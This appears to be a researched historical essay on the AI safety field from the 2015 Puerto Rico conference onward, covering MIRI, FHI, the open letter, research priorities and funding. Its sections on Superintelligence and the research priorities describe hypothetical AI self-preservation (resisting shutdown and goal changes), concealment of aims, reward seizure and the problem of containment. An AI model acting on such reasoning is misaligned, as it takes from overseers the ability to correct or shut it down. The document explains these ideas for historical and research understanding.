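# The AI safety research community from the 2015 Puerto Rico conference to the public concern of 2023 and 2024

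## People and ideas before 2015

AI safety is research on how to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence systems. The people who shaped today's field worried mainly about future systems far more capable than any that existed when they began. Much of their work concerns alignment, the problem of making a system pursue the goals its designers or users intend. *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, 2023), a history of the field, calls a system aligned if its behaviour fits somebody's values, whether those of one person, an organisation or all humanity. This definition does not specify whose values a system should follow, which is a separate question from how to instil them.

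The gravest harm under discussion is existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The second part of the definition covers scenarios researchers describe in which people survive but permanently lose control. The harms of systems already in use, such as bias and surveillance, belong to a separate field, AI ethics.

Many of the early recruits and much of the money came from effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and argument to find out how to do the most good. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, traces the movement's ideas to the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill. An early paper by Ord compared health programmes in poor countries and found that their cost-effectiveness differed by many orders of magnitude, so a donor who chose badly could lose 99% of the good the money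 might have done. If future people count as much as present ones, the same reasoning gives great weight to lowering the chance of extinction. In July 2013 Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran one of the first AI safety organisations, listed four focus areas for the movement, one of which was "the long term future", which included AI safety.

By one estimate, fewer than five people worked full time on AI alignment in 2014. Most academic AI researchers had paid the subject little attention, and a panel of prominent ones was doubtful after examining it. The two groups met in January 2015 at a conference in Puerto Rico.

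### The outsiders

Concern about machines smarter than people was decades old by 2015. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity would design still better machines, because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. For decades people did little with the idea except speculate. The astronomer Martin Rees placed two of its best-known popularisers, Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil, "at the very edge (or even beyond) the visionary fringe".

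Eliezer Yudkowsky, with Brian and Sabine Atkins, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in July 2000. At first he meant to build Good's machine. According to the online *Timeline of AI safety*, the institute's tax filings up to 2006 gave its purpose as creating a "Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". "Friendly" was Yudkowsky's term for a system whose actions are on the whole good for humanity. He expected that the first self-modifying AI to pass human level would improve itself so quickly that it would hold almost absolute physical power, so the only remaining question was what goals it would have. He proposed that it should act on what people would wish for if they knew more, thought faster and "had grown up farther together", wherever those wishes converge. He called this coherent extrapolated volition. As Burden points out, he did not settle how much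 convergence it requires.

At some point the institute stopped trying to hasten advanced AI and turned to its dangers. Burden could not establish when, but the closest available date is 2007, when the institute changed its stated purpose. It took its present name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in January 2013. Singularity University had just acquired the institute's conference, the Singularity Summit, and the institute wanted to avoid confusion between the two brands (MIRI, 2013). That April Muehlhauser, its executive director, announced a shift from public outreach towards mathematical research.

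In February 2009 Yudkowsky started LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and its failures, from essays he had written for an earlier blog, Overcoming Bias. That year the institute described the forum as a key venue for recruitment, since many of its visiting fellows had first heard of the institute there.

The earlier blog had begun at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom founded in 2005. FHI's first money came from James Martin, who gave the university more than £70 million that year. Only a small part reached Bostrom. It was enough for "a little space" for work on big-picture questions, as he put it in *The Misfit Prodigy*, a profile of him. Sandberg, who worked at FHI for most of its life and warns that his history is not unbiased, puts Martin's funding at £1.3 million for 2006 to 2012. In the early years that paid for only three salaried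 researchers besides the director. They wrote mostly about the ethics of human enhancement, partly because academic funders would pay for it.

AI became a main subject at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in Oxford almost by accident. In 2009 Nick Bostrom began a book on existential risk, but the chapter on AI kept growing until it became a separate book. FHI held its first conference on AI in January 2011, and hired Stuart Armstrong in 2011 and Daniel Dewey in 2012 to work on technical questions about AI. The institute later grew to about 40 staff, then lost them during a long conflict with Oxford's philosophy faculty, and closed in April 2024.

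Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) was the third of these organisations. Its founders were the philosopher Huw Price, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, and Martin Rees, who had been so doubtful about Vinge and Kurzweil. Rees was concerned about more than AI. The South China Morning Post quoted him as saying that the main threats to human survival now came from people rather than nature. The founders announced the centre in November 2012, before they had premises or long-term funding. Nine months later its acting manager, on part-time loan from FHI, reported in *Update on the establishment of Cambridge’s Centre for Study of Existential Risk* that Tallinn's seed donation was paying for the set-up and that the first large grant application was still under review. By then Stephen Hawking had joined the advisory board.

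These people were outsiders to computer science, though they had some useful contacts in AI. Demis Hassabis spoke at FHI's 2011 conference soon after co-founding DeepMind, the London AI company that Google bought in January 2014. Shane Legg, another DeepMind founder, had earlier won a prize of 10,000 Canadian dollars from the Singularity Institute.

### The AAAI panel of 2008–09

Academic AI researchers considered some of the same questions in the same years and reached a very different view. In 2008 Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher who was then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's professional society, convened a panel on long-term AI futures. He chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, including Andrew Ng, Tom Mitchell and Sebastian Thrun. They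 split into three groups, which covered long-term outcomes and control, nearer-term problems, and ethics and law. The participants conferred by email and telephone for months, then met at Asilomar in California at the end of February 2009.

The panel met at Asilomar as a deliberate allusion to the 1975 meeting there, at which molecular biologists discussed the dangers of recombinant DNA. But the panel's interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009), limited the comparison. The biologists had faced a sudden new power to modify genes and had already accepted a moratorium, whereas AI scientists said openly that they found the pace of their field somewhat disappointing.

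The panel reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and about any large-scale loss of control over intelligent systems. The group that examined these ideas suggested telling the public how unlikely such outcomes were, so that attention could return to shorter-term problems. The panellists still agreed that it was worth studying how to understand and verify the behaviour of complex systems, to minimise unexpected outcomes, and some wanted a proper definition of an intelligence explosion. Horvitz and Selman also listed practical concerns that look less remote now, such as malicious software that learns about its victims and systems that express feelings they do not have.

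The chairs recorded the scepticism but not the reasoning behind it. The closest they came to explaining it was the remark about disappointing progress. If that was why the panel was comfortable, faster progress could be expected to make it less so. In 2014 Horvitz launched a much longer inquiry into the effects of AI, and in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014) he traced its roots to the panel.

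### The argument of *Superintelligence*

Bostrom's *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, which began as a chapter and grew into a book, came out in 2014. He defined a superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, whatever it was made of.

1. How capable a system is and what it is trying to achieve can vary independently. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, called this the orthogonality thesis: with some caveats, more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Intelligence here means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. It does not include wisdom or kindness.
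2. Very different goals call for many of the same intermediate steps. A system that has been switched off cannot achieve anything, and one with more resources can usually achieve more. So a capable system has reason to avoid shutdown, to gather resources and to keep its goal from being changed, whatever the goal is. Steve Omohundro had made this point in 2008 in *The Basic AI Drives*; Bostrom's name for it was instrumental convergence.
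3. A capable system whose goal is even slightly wrong will therefore tend to work against the people who try to correct it, and if it is capable enough it will win.

The first step is a reply to the common hope that a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out for itself what is right. It concerns only which goals are possible, not which are likely. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defended a narrower version, arguing that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals could exist, both in theory and as physical machines.

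Bostrom's best-known illustration is a machine told to make as many paperclips as possible. It realizes that it could make more by turning the whole Earth, including people, into a factory, and that it should stop anyone from interfering. Asking for exactly one million paperclips and then a safe shutdown would not solve the problem, because the machine can never be quite certain that it counted correctly. Each recount makes it slightly more certain, so it has a reason to turn the planet into equipment for counting paperclips.

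A shutdown button does not solve the problem either. Nate Soares and colleagues, whose result Burden summarises, asked how much value a goal-seeking system should place on having its button pressed. If the value is too low, the system resists shutdown, and if it is too high, the system has a reason to behave so badly that its overseers must press the button. Making the system exactly indifferent also fails, because it then has an incentive to take large risks and force a shutdown whenever the outcome is less than excellent.

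Ben Garfinkel, who later worked at FHI, disputed the second step. He argued that even if most possible designs for a capable agent would make it seek power, it does not follow that the design people choose will do so. Most possible arrangements of open and closed windows on an aeroplane leave at least one open, yet aeroplanes fly with their windows closed because engineers select for that. In his view, AI developers would likewise notice misbehaviour in weaker systems and correct it in later ones. He added that understanding what an operator wants is part of being intelligent, so capability and alignment may advance together more than Bostrom supposed.

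Burden accepts the logic of Garfinkel's objection but disputes whether its conditions would hold. Correction by trial and error requires gradual progress and visible faults. An engineer can see an open window, but a system that had learned to conceal its aims might look well designed until it was strong enough to act on them, and skill at deception could appear suddenly even if other abilities grew slowly. Garfinkel's objection still seriously weakens the argument, because the danger no longer follows from the nature of goals alone. It also depends on how systems acquire their goals and whether anyone can check them, and in 2014 researchers had little to test these questions on.

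### Why AI researchers became readier to listen

Neural networks, programs loosely modelled on the brain that learn from examples, were already decades old when, from about 2012, better hardware let researchers build them with many layers, a technique called deep learning, and train them on far more data. They became very good at recognising images, and DeepMind began teaching them to play Atari video games. The computing power used for the leading systems had doubled roughly every two years for half a century. In the data that Burden reproduces, it then doubled about every six months until around 2015.

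Selman, who had co-chaired the AAAI panel, described how his colleagues' views had changed in his slides in *Intelligence Explosion*. In 2009, he wrote, the general feeling was that the field needed careful study but no urgent action, and that the warnings came from outside AI and were too alarmist. Five years later "a good fraction" of AI researchers had changed their minds. The main reason he gave was that machines were at last beginning to see and hear. For fifty years researchers had written programs for reasoning, search and planning, assuming that something else would supply the perceptions, but nothing could. In his view, even Stanley, a self-driving car of 2005, had driven around "blind". Once perception worked, engineers could suddenly use these older techniques.

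He was also struck that hardly anyone had predicted it. The core ideas dated from the mid-1980s, and many researchers had abandoned neural networks before computers became fast enough for them. Google, Facebook and Baidu were now investing in the field on an unprecedented scale. There was still much that machines couldn't do, and nobody knew whether they could manage common sense, such as knowing which object is made of Styrofoam when a large ball crashes through a table.

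Selman was reporting an impression and had no survey to support it, though he was well placed to judge. He did not list Bostrom's book among his reasons. Sandberg, Bostrom's colleague for many years, credits the book with helping to start a worldwide conversation, and it reached people whom AI researchers could not ignore. Elon Musk, who had praised it, called AI humanity's "biggest existential threat" in October 2014, and Hawking told the BBC in December that advanced AI could end the human race. It seems likely that the book supplied the argument and that progress in the laboratories made it harder to dismiss. Even so, Selman saw no consensus on what to do. The biologists of 1975 had the option of banning certain experiments, but a dangerous AI system would rely on the same methods as a useful one. He thought it more promising to build safeguards into the systems, including limits that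 engineers could prove the systems would respect. This was similar to the verification research that the panel had favoured in 2009.

### The name "AI safety"

Selman wrote "Friendly AI by design" under the heading of safeguards and credited the phrase to Stuart Russell, a leading computer scientist at Berkeley, so academics were still using Yudkowsky's old word "Friendly". The term that replaced it, "AI safety", was much broader. David Krueger, in *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, dates the adoption of the new term to around 2015 and regards it as an attempt to make work on existential risk respectable by grouping it with problems such as stopping self-driving cars from crashing. His example is the 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*.

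Krueger, a machine-learning researcher and long-standing member of the community he describes, offers this as his own view of its motives. A more innocent reading, compatible with his, is that the broader name simply described a shared technical interest, since the 2009 panel had wanted better ways to verify complex systems even though it doubted that anyone would lose control of them. Krueger remembers "alignment" coming into use at about the same time as the broader name, for the specific problem of keeping a superintelligent system from turning on people in pursuit of the wrong goals.

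The broad name "AI safety" brought in researchers who did not share the original worry. When Krueger became a founding research director at the British government's AI safety institute, his fellow director called himself an AI safety researcher but not an "AI existential safety" researcher. Krueger writes that people in the community had by then popularised the longer term to undo the dilution of "AI safety", which had once seemed useful.

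## The Puerto Rico conference and the meetings that followed

The MIT physicist Max Tegmark and four others founded the Future of Life Institute (FLI) in 2014. Its Puerto Rico conference, "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges", ran from 2 to 5 January 2015 in San Juan. About 80 people attended, including AI researchers from universities and companies, economists, lawyers and staff of MIRI, FHI and CSER. Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded FLI and CSER, supported the conference along with both organisations.

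The organisers wanted candid discussion, and no journalists attended. The Chatham House rule lets people repeat what they heard as long as they do not reveal who said it, but the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) set out a stricter version, under which nobody was to share a talk or a remark without the speaker's permission. A critical press article, which the blog ePanorama reposted in *Stephen Hawking talking technology*, called the meeting "a genuinely secretive event". Because of these restrictions, nearly everything known about the discussions, apart from the slides that speakers agreed to release, comes from people who organised the conference or took part in it.

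### Who met, and what they discussed

The eleven members of the scientific organising committee came mostly from the AI establishment. They included all three founders of DeepMind, Google's director of research Peter Norvig, Stuart Russell of Berkeley (Norvig's co-author on the standard AI textbook), and Francesca Rossi, president of the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI). Horvitz and Selman, the chairs of the sceptical AAAI panel, were also members, but nobody from MIRI or FHI was. An AI professor would therefore have seen an invitation as coming from colleagues.

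The programme had four themes, each with a session of about three hours, and left the early afternoons free for small groups on the beach. The first session covered jobs and the economy. On Sunday morning Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon and Dileep George of the AI company Vicarious discussed how and when anyone might build human-level AI. The organisers asked people to save questions about ethics and the goals of such machines for the afternoon. The last session, on Monday, covered law and ethics, including who is liable when an autonomous system does harm.

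The Sunday afternoon session was called "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" The speakers were Nick Bostrom, Selman, Tallinn and Elon Musk, and the panellists included Shane Legg of DeepMind, Vernor Vinge and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Selman's panel had doubted the idea six years earlier, and he now shared a session with two of the people who had done most to spread it. McMillan (2015), reporting for Wired in *AI Has Arrived, and That Really Worries the World’s Brightest Minds*, thought it remarkable that someone as prominent as Musk would address an AI ethics conference, since such events had long been "the domain of obscure academics".

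The participants' biographies in the Future of Life Institute's *The Future of AI* (2015) include two less famous guests, the doctoral students Paul Christiano and Owain Evans, who both went on to lead research on alignment.

### The open letter

The conference resulted in an open letter calling for more research on "robust and beneficial" AI. A week later, on 11 January, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) announced that more than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed it. According to the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), Russell, Tegmark and FHI's Daniel Dewey wrote the first draft. FLI then opened the letter for anyone to sign, and it gathered more than 8,000 signatures within about a year.

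Most of the four-paragraph letter is a cheerful account of progress in AI, and it describes the end of disease and poverty as "not unfathomable". Its only recommendation is more research to ensure that increasingly capable systems are robust and beneficial, which it explains as "our AI systems must do what we want them to do".

The Future of Life Institute's letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), does not mention extinction or superintelligence. It uses the word "control" only in "control theory", a branch of engineering, and refers to "potential pitfalls" without naming one. It does not ask anyone to slow down, propose any regulation or give a date by which the research would be needed. Brustein (2023), in *To Fear AI, or Not, That Is the Question*, described the tone of the conference's documents as "predominantly upbeat". Some readers saw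 more in the letter than it said. CIO Australia, in *Tech industry wants to develop AI, smart machines sensibly*, reported that the signatories were concerned about AI "developing beyond human control".

The letter's mildness made it easy to sign but also makes the signatures hard to interpret. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, the best-known researchers in deep learning, and Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI. The charity evaluator GiveWell had sent someone to San Juan and later helped to fund the field through its Open Philanthropy Project. In *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (GiveWell, 2015), it admitted that it did not know how many signatories meant to endorse research on loss of control, but argued that this hardly affected the case for acting. If they did mean to endorse it, experts took the danger seriously.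 If they did not, they had signed a document that raised the danger without publicly disclaiming it, so the people best placed to examine the question were probably not examining it, and others should err on the side of preparing.

That argument leaves out a third kind of signatory, someone who had thought about loss of control, considered it remote, and signed because the other research seemed worthwhile. At least one such signatory spoke up at the Asilomar meeting two years later.

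### The research priorities

The danger GiveWell had in mind appears in a longer document attached to the open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016). AAAI's *AI Magazine* published the document at the end of 2015 and also printed the open letter as a *Letter to the Editor*.

The short-term part begins with questions of economics and law, including which jobs machines will take over and in what order, and whether anyone can define autonomy precisely enough to ban autonomous weapons. The authors remark that if self-driving cars halved the number of road deaths in the United States, the manufacturers might get 20,000 lawsuits instead of 20,000 thank-you notes. The rest of the short-term part covers computer science under four headings: verification, validity, security and control. The long-term part uses the same four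 headings for systems that could learn as broadly as people and outdo them at most intellectual tasks.

"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" describes verification as proving that a system has some formally stated property, and sums it up as "Did I build the system right?" Engineers had done this for seL4, the core of an operating system, by proving mathematically that it met its specification. A robot is harder to verify because its designers know only part of the world it will work in. One option is to prove only that it acts correctly given what it knows. The long-term question is whether a system that rewrites itself can prove that its next version will be safe. Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem is an obstacle to the obvious method. A consistent formal system of sufficient power cannot prove its own consistency, so it cannot simply prove the reliability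 of a successor that reasons the same way.

Validity is the question "Did I build the right system?" The authors write the result of a verification as a conditional:

*If the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ.*

A system can satisfy such a theorem and still do harm, because φ may be false in the real world or ψ may not be what anyone wanted. Their example of a bad ψ is a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible. If it can empty its own container, it will repeatedly dump the dirt on the floor and clean it up again. The requirement should have been a clean floor. No theorem can rule out this kind of mistake, because nobody has a formal definition of "desirable" to check ψ against.

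The mistake is more harmful and harder to avoid with very capable systems. Russell and his co-authors give the example of turning an entire body of law into a mathematical function for a machine to maximise. Even a literal translation was far out of reach, and it would be unsatisfactory anyway, because legislators assume that people will apply the law with flexibility and common sense. Training a system by rewarding it is also risky, because a sophisticated system may try to seize control of the reward. They suggest inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine works out what people want by watching what they do. Russell had helped to develop the method, so he had a professional interest in it.

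Security means keeping attackers out. In the short term, the attacker might be a hacker who exploits a bug in a system that people depend on. In the long term, it could be the AI system itself, and the question is whether engineers can build a "container" that would hold it. If no container works for every possible system, it may help to design the system and its container together, so that each makes up for the other's weaknesses.

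Control covers the case where the other measures have failed, summed up by the question "OK, I built the system wrong; can I fix it?" For a self-driving car, designers have to decide when and how it should hand control back to a person. For an advanced system, the problem is instrumental convergence, meaning that a machine with almost any goal has a reason to resist being switched off. The document introduces the word "corrigible" for a system without this resistance and proposes looking for decision procedures that would produce one. It also suggests testing whether goals of limited scope, or a strong preference for the near future, would make a system less inclined to accumulate resources.

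Nobody could build such a machine in 2015, but Russell and colleagues argue that the research was justified as long as the chance of someone eventually building one was more than negligible, just as people insure homes they don't expect to burn down. They also argue that experts who rule out a technology have a poor record. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford called nuclear energy "moonshine" less than a day before Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction. The Rutherford story is good evidence against confident denial but little evidence of how likely advanced AI was. The insurance comparison is also imperfect, because a policy pays out if the house burns, while research on machines that do not exist yet may not apply to the ones people eventually build. The best answer to this worry is that much of the list, such as the vacuum cleaner problem, concerned systems that already existed.

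The document quoted both the AAAI panel's doubts and its wish for more research. It also drew on outsiders' work, citing at least six technical reports that MIRI had issued in 2014. MIRI's executive director, Nate Soares, recounted in *An Astounding Year*, a blog post from the summer of 2015, that MIRI had written a series of overview papers specially for San Juan. Through the document, problems that had circulated mainly on LessWrong and in MIRI's reports reached the members of AAAI as part of computer science, alongside familiar work on software verification and self-driving cars.

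### AI conferences in 2015 and the Asilomar principles

Safety also gained a place at the large AI conferences that year. At AAAI's meeting in January, Toby Walsh organised a first workshop on AI, ethics and society, and Russell spoke to about 500 people about the long-term future of AI. At IJCAI in Buenos Aires in the summer, Russell and Walsh presented another FLI open letter, which called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons. More than 3,000 AI and robotics researchers signed it. In December, the Neural Information Processing Systems conference (NIPS) held a symposium called "Algorithms Among Us", with a panel on long-term research priorities. These details come from FLI's own account of its year, *2015: An Amazing Year in Review* (Conn, 2015). Most of these events were about AI's effects on society in general, and losing control of AI was one topic among several.

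FLI held its second large meeting in January 2017 at Asilomar, where the biologists and the AAAI panel had met before. This time the organisers wanted principles for the whole field. *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (Future of Life Institute, 2017) describes the process. The organisers collected existing opinions on how to manage AI, condensed them into a list and sent it to the participants for comment. At the meeting, small groups rewrote the list, sometimes producing rival versions of the same principle. Everyone then voted on every version, and the organisers kept only those that at least 90% supported. Gizmodo Australia reported that discussions were "often contentious", but 23 principles passed.

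The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) went well beyond the 2015 letter. Five of the principles concern research, including a call for developers to cooperate so that competition does not lead them to cut corners on safety. Thirteen concern ethics and values, such as privacy, shared prosperity and human control. The last five concern the longer term and cover subjects the letter had avoided. They include planning for "catastrophic or existential risks" in proportion to their expected impact and strict controls on AI systems that improve or copy themselves. Under the final principle, superintelligence should be developed only "in the service of widely shared ethical ideals".

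Requiring 90% agreement favours statements that are hard to disagree with, as some of the principles show. Under "Capability Caution", people should avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI because there is no consensus. Daniel Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, signed the principles and agreed with this one because, as a scientist, he opposed any unjustified assumptions. But it bothered him because he thought it implied that superhuman AI might arrive very soon, which he considered a distraction from job losses and from terrorists who might program an AI system to kill. Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville defended the principle by analogy with cryptography, where researchers assume the worst case by default. He argued that if they prepare for the most capable AI and it never comes, they have lost little. This does not answer Weld's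 concern that nearer problems would get less attention.

Weld had signed the 2015 letter too. He had clearly thought about loss of control and ranked it low. GiveWell's argument did not account for signatories like him, though nobody knows how many others there were.

The Asilomar principles were not binding. In the Future of Life Institute's *FLI January 2017 Newsletter* (2017), the organisers hoped only that they would give people material for discussion and "aspirational goals". According to TechTarget's *Asilomar AI Principles*, the state of California endorsed them in 2018, and a resolution in the California Legislature's 2023–24 session, *CA ACR96*, listed all 23.

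### The second Puerto Rico meeting

FLI returned to Puerto Rico in January 2019 for a meeting called "Beneficial AGI". AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning a system with roughly the range of human intellectual abilities. The subject had taken up one afternoon in 2015 and now took up nearly the whole programme. Gronlund (2019), in *Beneficial AGI 2019*, explained that FLI wanted to look further ahead because so many groups were now working on present and near-future AI. The meeting opened with a two-day technical workshop, followed by a two-and-a-half-day conference for a wider group.

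The organisers surveyed participants about their long-term goals and then held panels on the questions that divided them most. These included "Should we build superintelligence?", "Who or what should be in control?" and whether people would prefer AGI to be conscious. The corresponding session in 2015 had been about whether an intelligence explosion was science or fiction.

Speakers also presented research. Jan Leike of DeepMind spoke on how to align agents as they become more capable. Amanda Askell of OpenAI, which had not existed in January 2015, spoke on using debate between AI systems to help people supervise them. Scott Garrabrant presented MIRI's work on agents that are part of the world they reason about, and Victoria Krakovna, an FLI co-founder who had joined DeepMind, spoke on how to measure a system's unwanted side effects. Speakers from Peking University, the Chinese Academy of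 Sciences and the internet company Tencent took part, whereas the San Juan programme of 2015 had listed no speaker from a Chinese institution. One debate was still about Weld's question of whether near-term and long-term safety work help each other or compete.

### Was San Juan the turning point?

In a 2015 post, Soares wrote that "the turning point occurred in January 2015" and predicted that some people would one day call the conference the birthplace of the field of AI alignment. He had arrived expecting to defend the idea that superintelligent machines are dangerous, but found "a rapidly-formed consensus" that there were serious problems to work on.

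He was not a neutral witness, since MIRI had just received $300,000 in grants from FLI and its summer fundraiser began the day after he published the post. He also told MIRI's donors that they deserved part of the credit. FLI made a similar claim in Conn's review, which says that relatively few AI researchers were thinking about safety before the conference and that "essentially everyone" there had signed the letter by the end. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, CSER's executive director, was more careful. In *The Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2015), he said that the conference, the research before it and the support for the letter might together prove "a pivotal moment", and he attributed the timing to the success of deep learning.

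The order of events counts against the strong version of the claim. *Superintelligence* was published before the conference, and Musk had promoted it on Twitter, warning that AI was potentially "more dangerous than nukes", according to The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday*. In October 2014 he said at MIT that building AI was like "summoning the demon" and that governments should start regulating it, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Will the machines take over?*. Before his own warning to the BBC, Hawking had written an article with Russell, Tegmark and the physicist Frank Wilczek, comparing humanity to people who hear that a superior alien civilisation will land in a few decades and do almost nothing about it. So Russell, the most important convert from mainstream AI, was publicly worried before he helped to organise the conference.

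Other AI researchers were also turning to these questions, as Selman had observed. The AAAI workshop took place in the same month as the San Juan meeting. Conferences usually settle their workshops months ahead, so Walsh had almost certainly planned it before that meeting.

The conference did not settle the argument. FLI celebrated a December 2015 Washington Post article as a sign that its cause had gone mainstream. An anonymous reader, summarizing the same article in Slashdot's *The AI Anxiety*, wrote that "actual experts continue to dismiss such worries as premature". These accounts are compatible, since a subject can become respectable to discuss while most specialists still think the danger is far away.

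Even so, the meeting did what the book and the warnings had not: it made the concern harder for computer scientists to dismiss and gave them problems to work on. Bostrom was a philosopher, and neither Musk nor Hawking was an AI researcher, so a sceptical computer scientist could dismiss all three as outsiders more easily than a letter from the president of AAAI, the founders of DeepMind and the standard textbook's authors. The warnings had also given researchers little to do, whereas the priorities document listed problems that a graduate student could start on. Tegmark (2015) wrote in *Let's Get Prepared!* that the interesting question about AI was not what people think about it "but what we do about it". This fits the experience of GiveWell, whose staff had been trying to find out why mainstream computer scientists ignored the arguments, and stopped to wait for the conference when they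 heard about it. Afterwards they wrote that those scientists had given the subject only limited attention before the letter.

Personal contacts mattered too. Within months, Russell and Selman became official research advisers to MIRI, whose ideas previously had few defenders in university departments. At the end of the meeting, Musk promised $10 million for research on the new agenda.

Opinion among AI researchers seems to have been shifting already, and would probably have kept shifting without San Juan. The conference gave people who had been reaching similar conclusions separately a common list of problems, backed by well-known figures, and money to start work.

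## Who paid for the research

### The grant competition of 2015

Elon Musk gave FLI $10 million to distribute, and the gift became public on 15 January 2015, ten days after the San Juan conference ended. CSER (2015) reported that most of the money would pay for technical AI research and the rest for work in fields such as economics, law and ethics. Kumar (2015), in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, quoted Musk's reason for giving, which was that leading AI researchers were saying AI safety was important and "I agree with them". The researchers he meant were the signatories of the open letter, many of whom had never said which dangers they had in mind.

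FLI planned to spend about $6 million in a first round. It invited proposals for research projects by individuals or small teams, and for new centres on policy and forecasting. Nearly 300 applicants applied. AI experts reviewed the applications, FLI asked the more promising applicants for a second proposal, and a panel met in late June to consider these. On 1 July FLI announced 37 winning projects, which would share about $7 million over up to three years. It kept the other $4 million of Musk's money for whichever areas later looked most promising.

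A second donor, the Open Philanthropy Project, raised the first round from $6 million to $7 million. Open Philanthropy grew out of a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. In March 2015 it had made risks from AI one of its priorities. According to Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), Howie Lempel, its programme officer for global catastrophes, read the first-round applications with Dario Amodei, an AI researcher who advised Open Philanthropy and later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. They concluded that $6 million would leave good proposals unfunded. In May they told FLI to expect at least $1 million, and after the panel's meeting they settled on $1,186,000, enough to fund every proposal that the panel had rated among the strongest.

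The extra money also made it easier to fund short projects. Musk's gift provided $2 million a year for three years, and most applicants wanted the same amount in each year of their project. If FLI funded a one-year project from the first year's money, it had no matching use for the same sum in the second and third years. Lempel persuaded many applicants to spread short projects over a longer period, and Open Philanthropy's grant could cover those that stayed short.

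The winners included both established academics and outsiders. Stuart Russell, Owain Evans and Paul Christiano each led a project on how machines could learn what people value. Tom Dietterich, the president of AAAI, proposed learning systems that could detect situations their designers had not anticipated. Manuela Veloso, a past president of AAAI, wanted AI systems to explain their decisions to people. MIRI's Benja Fallenstein worked on aligning superintelligent systems, Heather Roff on human control of autonomous weapons, and Michael Webb on the economic effects of AI. Oxford and Cambridge received money for a joint centre on AI policy.

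### What the donor thought went wrong

Open Philanthropy was pleased with the competition overall, but its account, which FLI's staff read before publication, listed several problems. The most serious may have been the pressure to keep budgets small. On the advice of the first-round reviewers, FLI told finalists that proposals for less than $100,000 were more likely to succeed, so applicants had to write a long proposal on an unfamiliar subject for a small sum. Several told Open Philanthropy that they were thinking of withdrawing. They stayed, but some applicants from leading institutions withdrew strong proposals between the rounds, and deep learning ended up "somewhat under-represented" among the winners. Open Philanthropy didn't ask those applicants why they withdrew, so the link with budgets is a guess. The gap was unfortunate because progress in deep learning was the main reason AI researchers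 had begun to take safety seriously.

In its *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017), Open Philanthropy expressed some surprise that many of the projects FLI funded ran for three years on about $60,000 a year, less than the expected cost of one graduate student. FLI also capped overheads, the share of a grant that a university takes for general running costs, at 15%. Some applicants did not know whether they were supposed to negotiate this cap with their universities.

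Another difficulty was that FLI was asking Open Philanthropy for money while also advising it on the quality of the proposals. Before the second round, FLI polled the reviewers and gave Open Philanthropy an estimate of the number of high-quality applications. When Open Philanthropy read the applications itself, it thought them good overall but found significantly fewer very strong ones than the estimate implied.

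Open Philanthropy also disclosed personal ties at length. FHI's Daniel Dewey, who did much of the work of running the competition, was a friend and former colleague of Nick Beckstead, who helped decide to add money. Five applicants were associated with FHI, where Beckstead had worked. MIRI submitted two proposals. Its former director, Luke Muehlhauser, was by then a GiveWell analyst, and its current director, Nate Soares, shared a house with two others. Dewey later joined Open Philanthropy to run its AI grants.

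The field had so few full-time researchers a year earlier that a donor who knew the subject would almost inevitably know the applicants. Open Philanthropy thought that the panel had judged proposals on quality, without favouring either mainstream academics or the existing safety community, though it was hardly a neutral judge. Two years later it counted eight grants to people or organisations within effective altruism, and thought the recipients would probably have done similar work without them.

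The 2017 review also tried to work out what the $1,186,000 had bought. About eight of the 37 projects had been below the funding cut-off when Open Philanthropy decided to give. After a year, six of the eight had gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected. Amodei had also argued for 11 proposals that would probably have failed in the first round without his support. Ten of them advanced, and four eventually won grants.

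FLI counted 43 peer-reviewed papers from the whole competition and 87 workshops that its grantees had organised or joined. Open Philanthropy thought its own contribution to these results was probably fairly small, because the competition would have gone ahead without it. Lempel believed the money was well spent but was less sure about the time he had put in. The review also raised the worry that researchers could win grants by describing their existing work as safety research, without changing what they did. If many did so, the number of papers would overstate the competition's effect.

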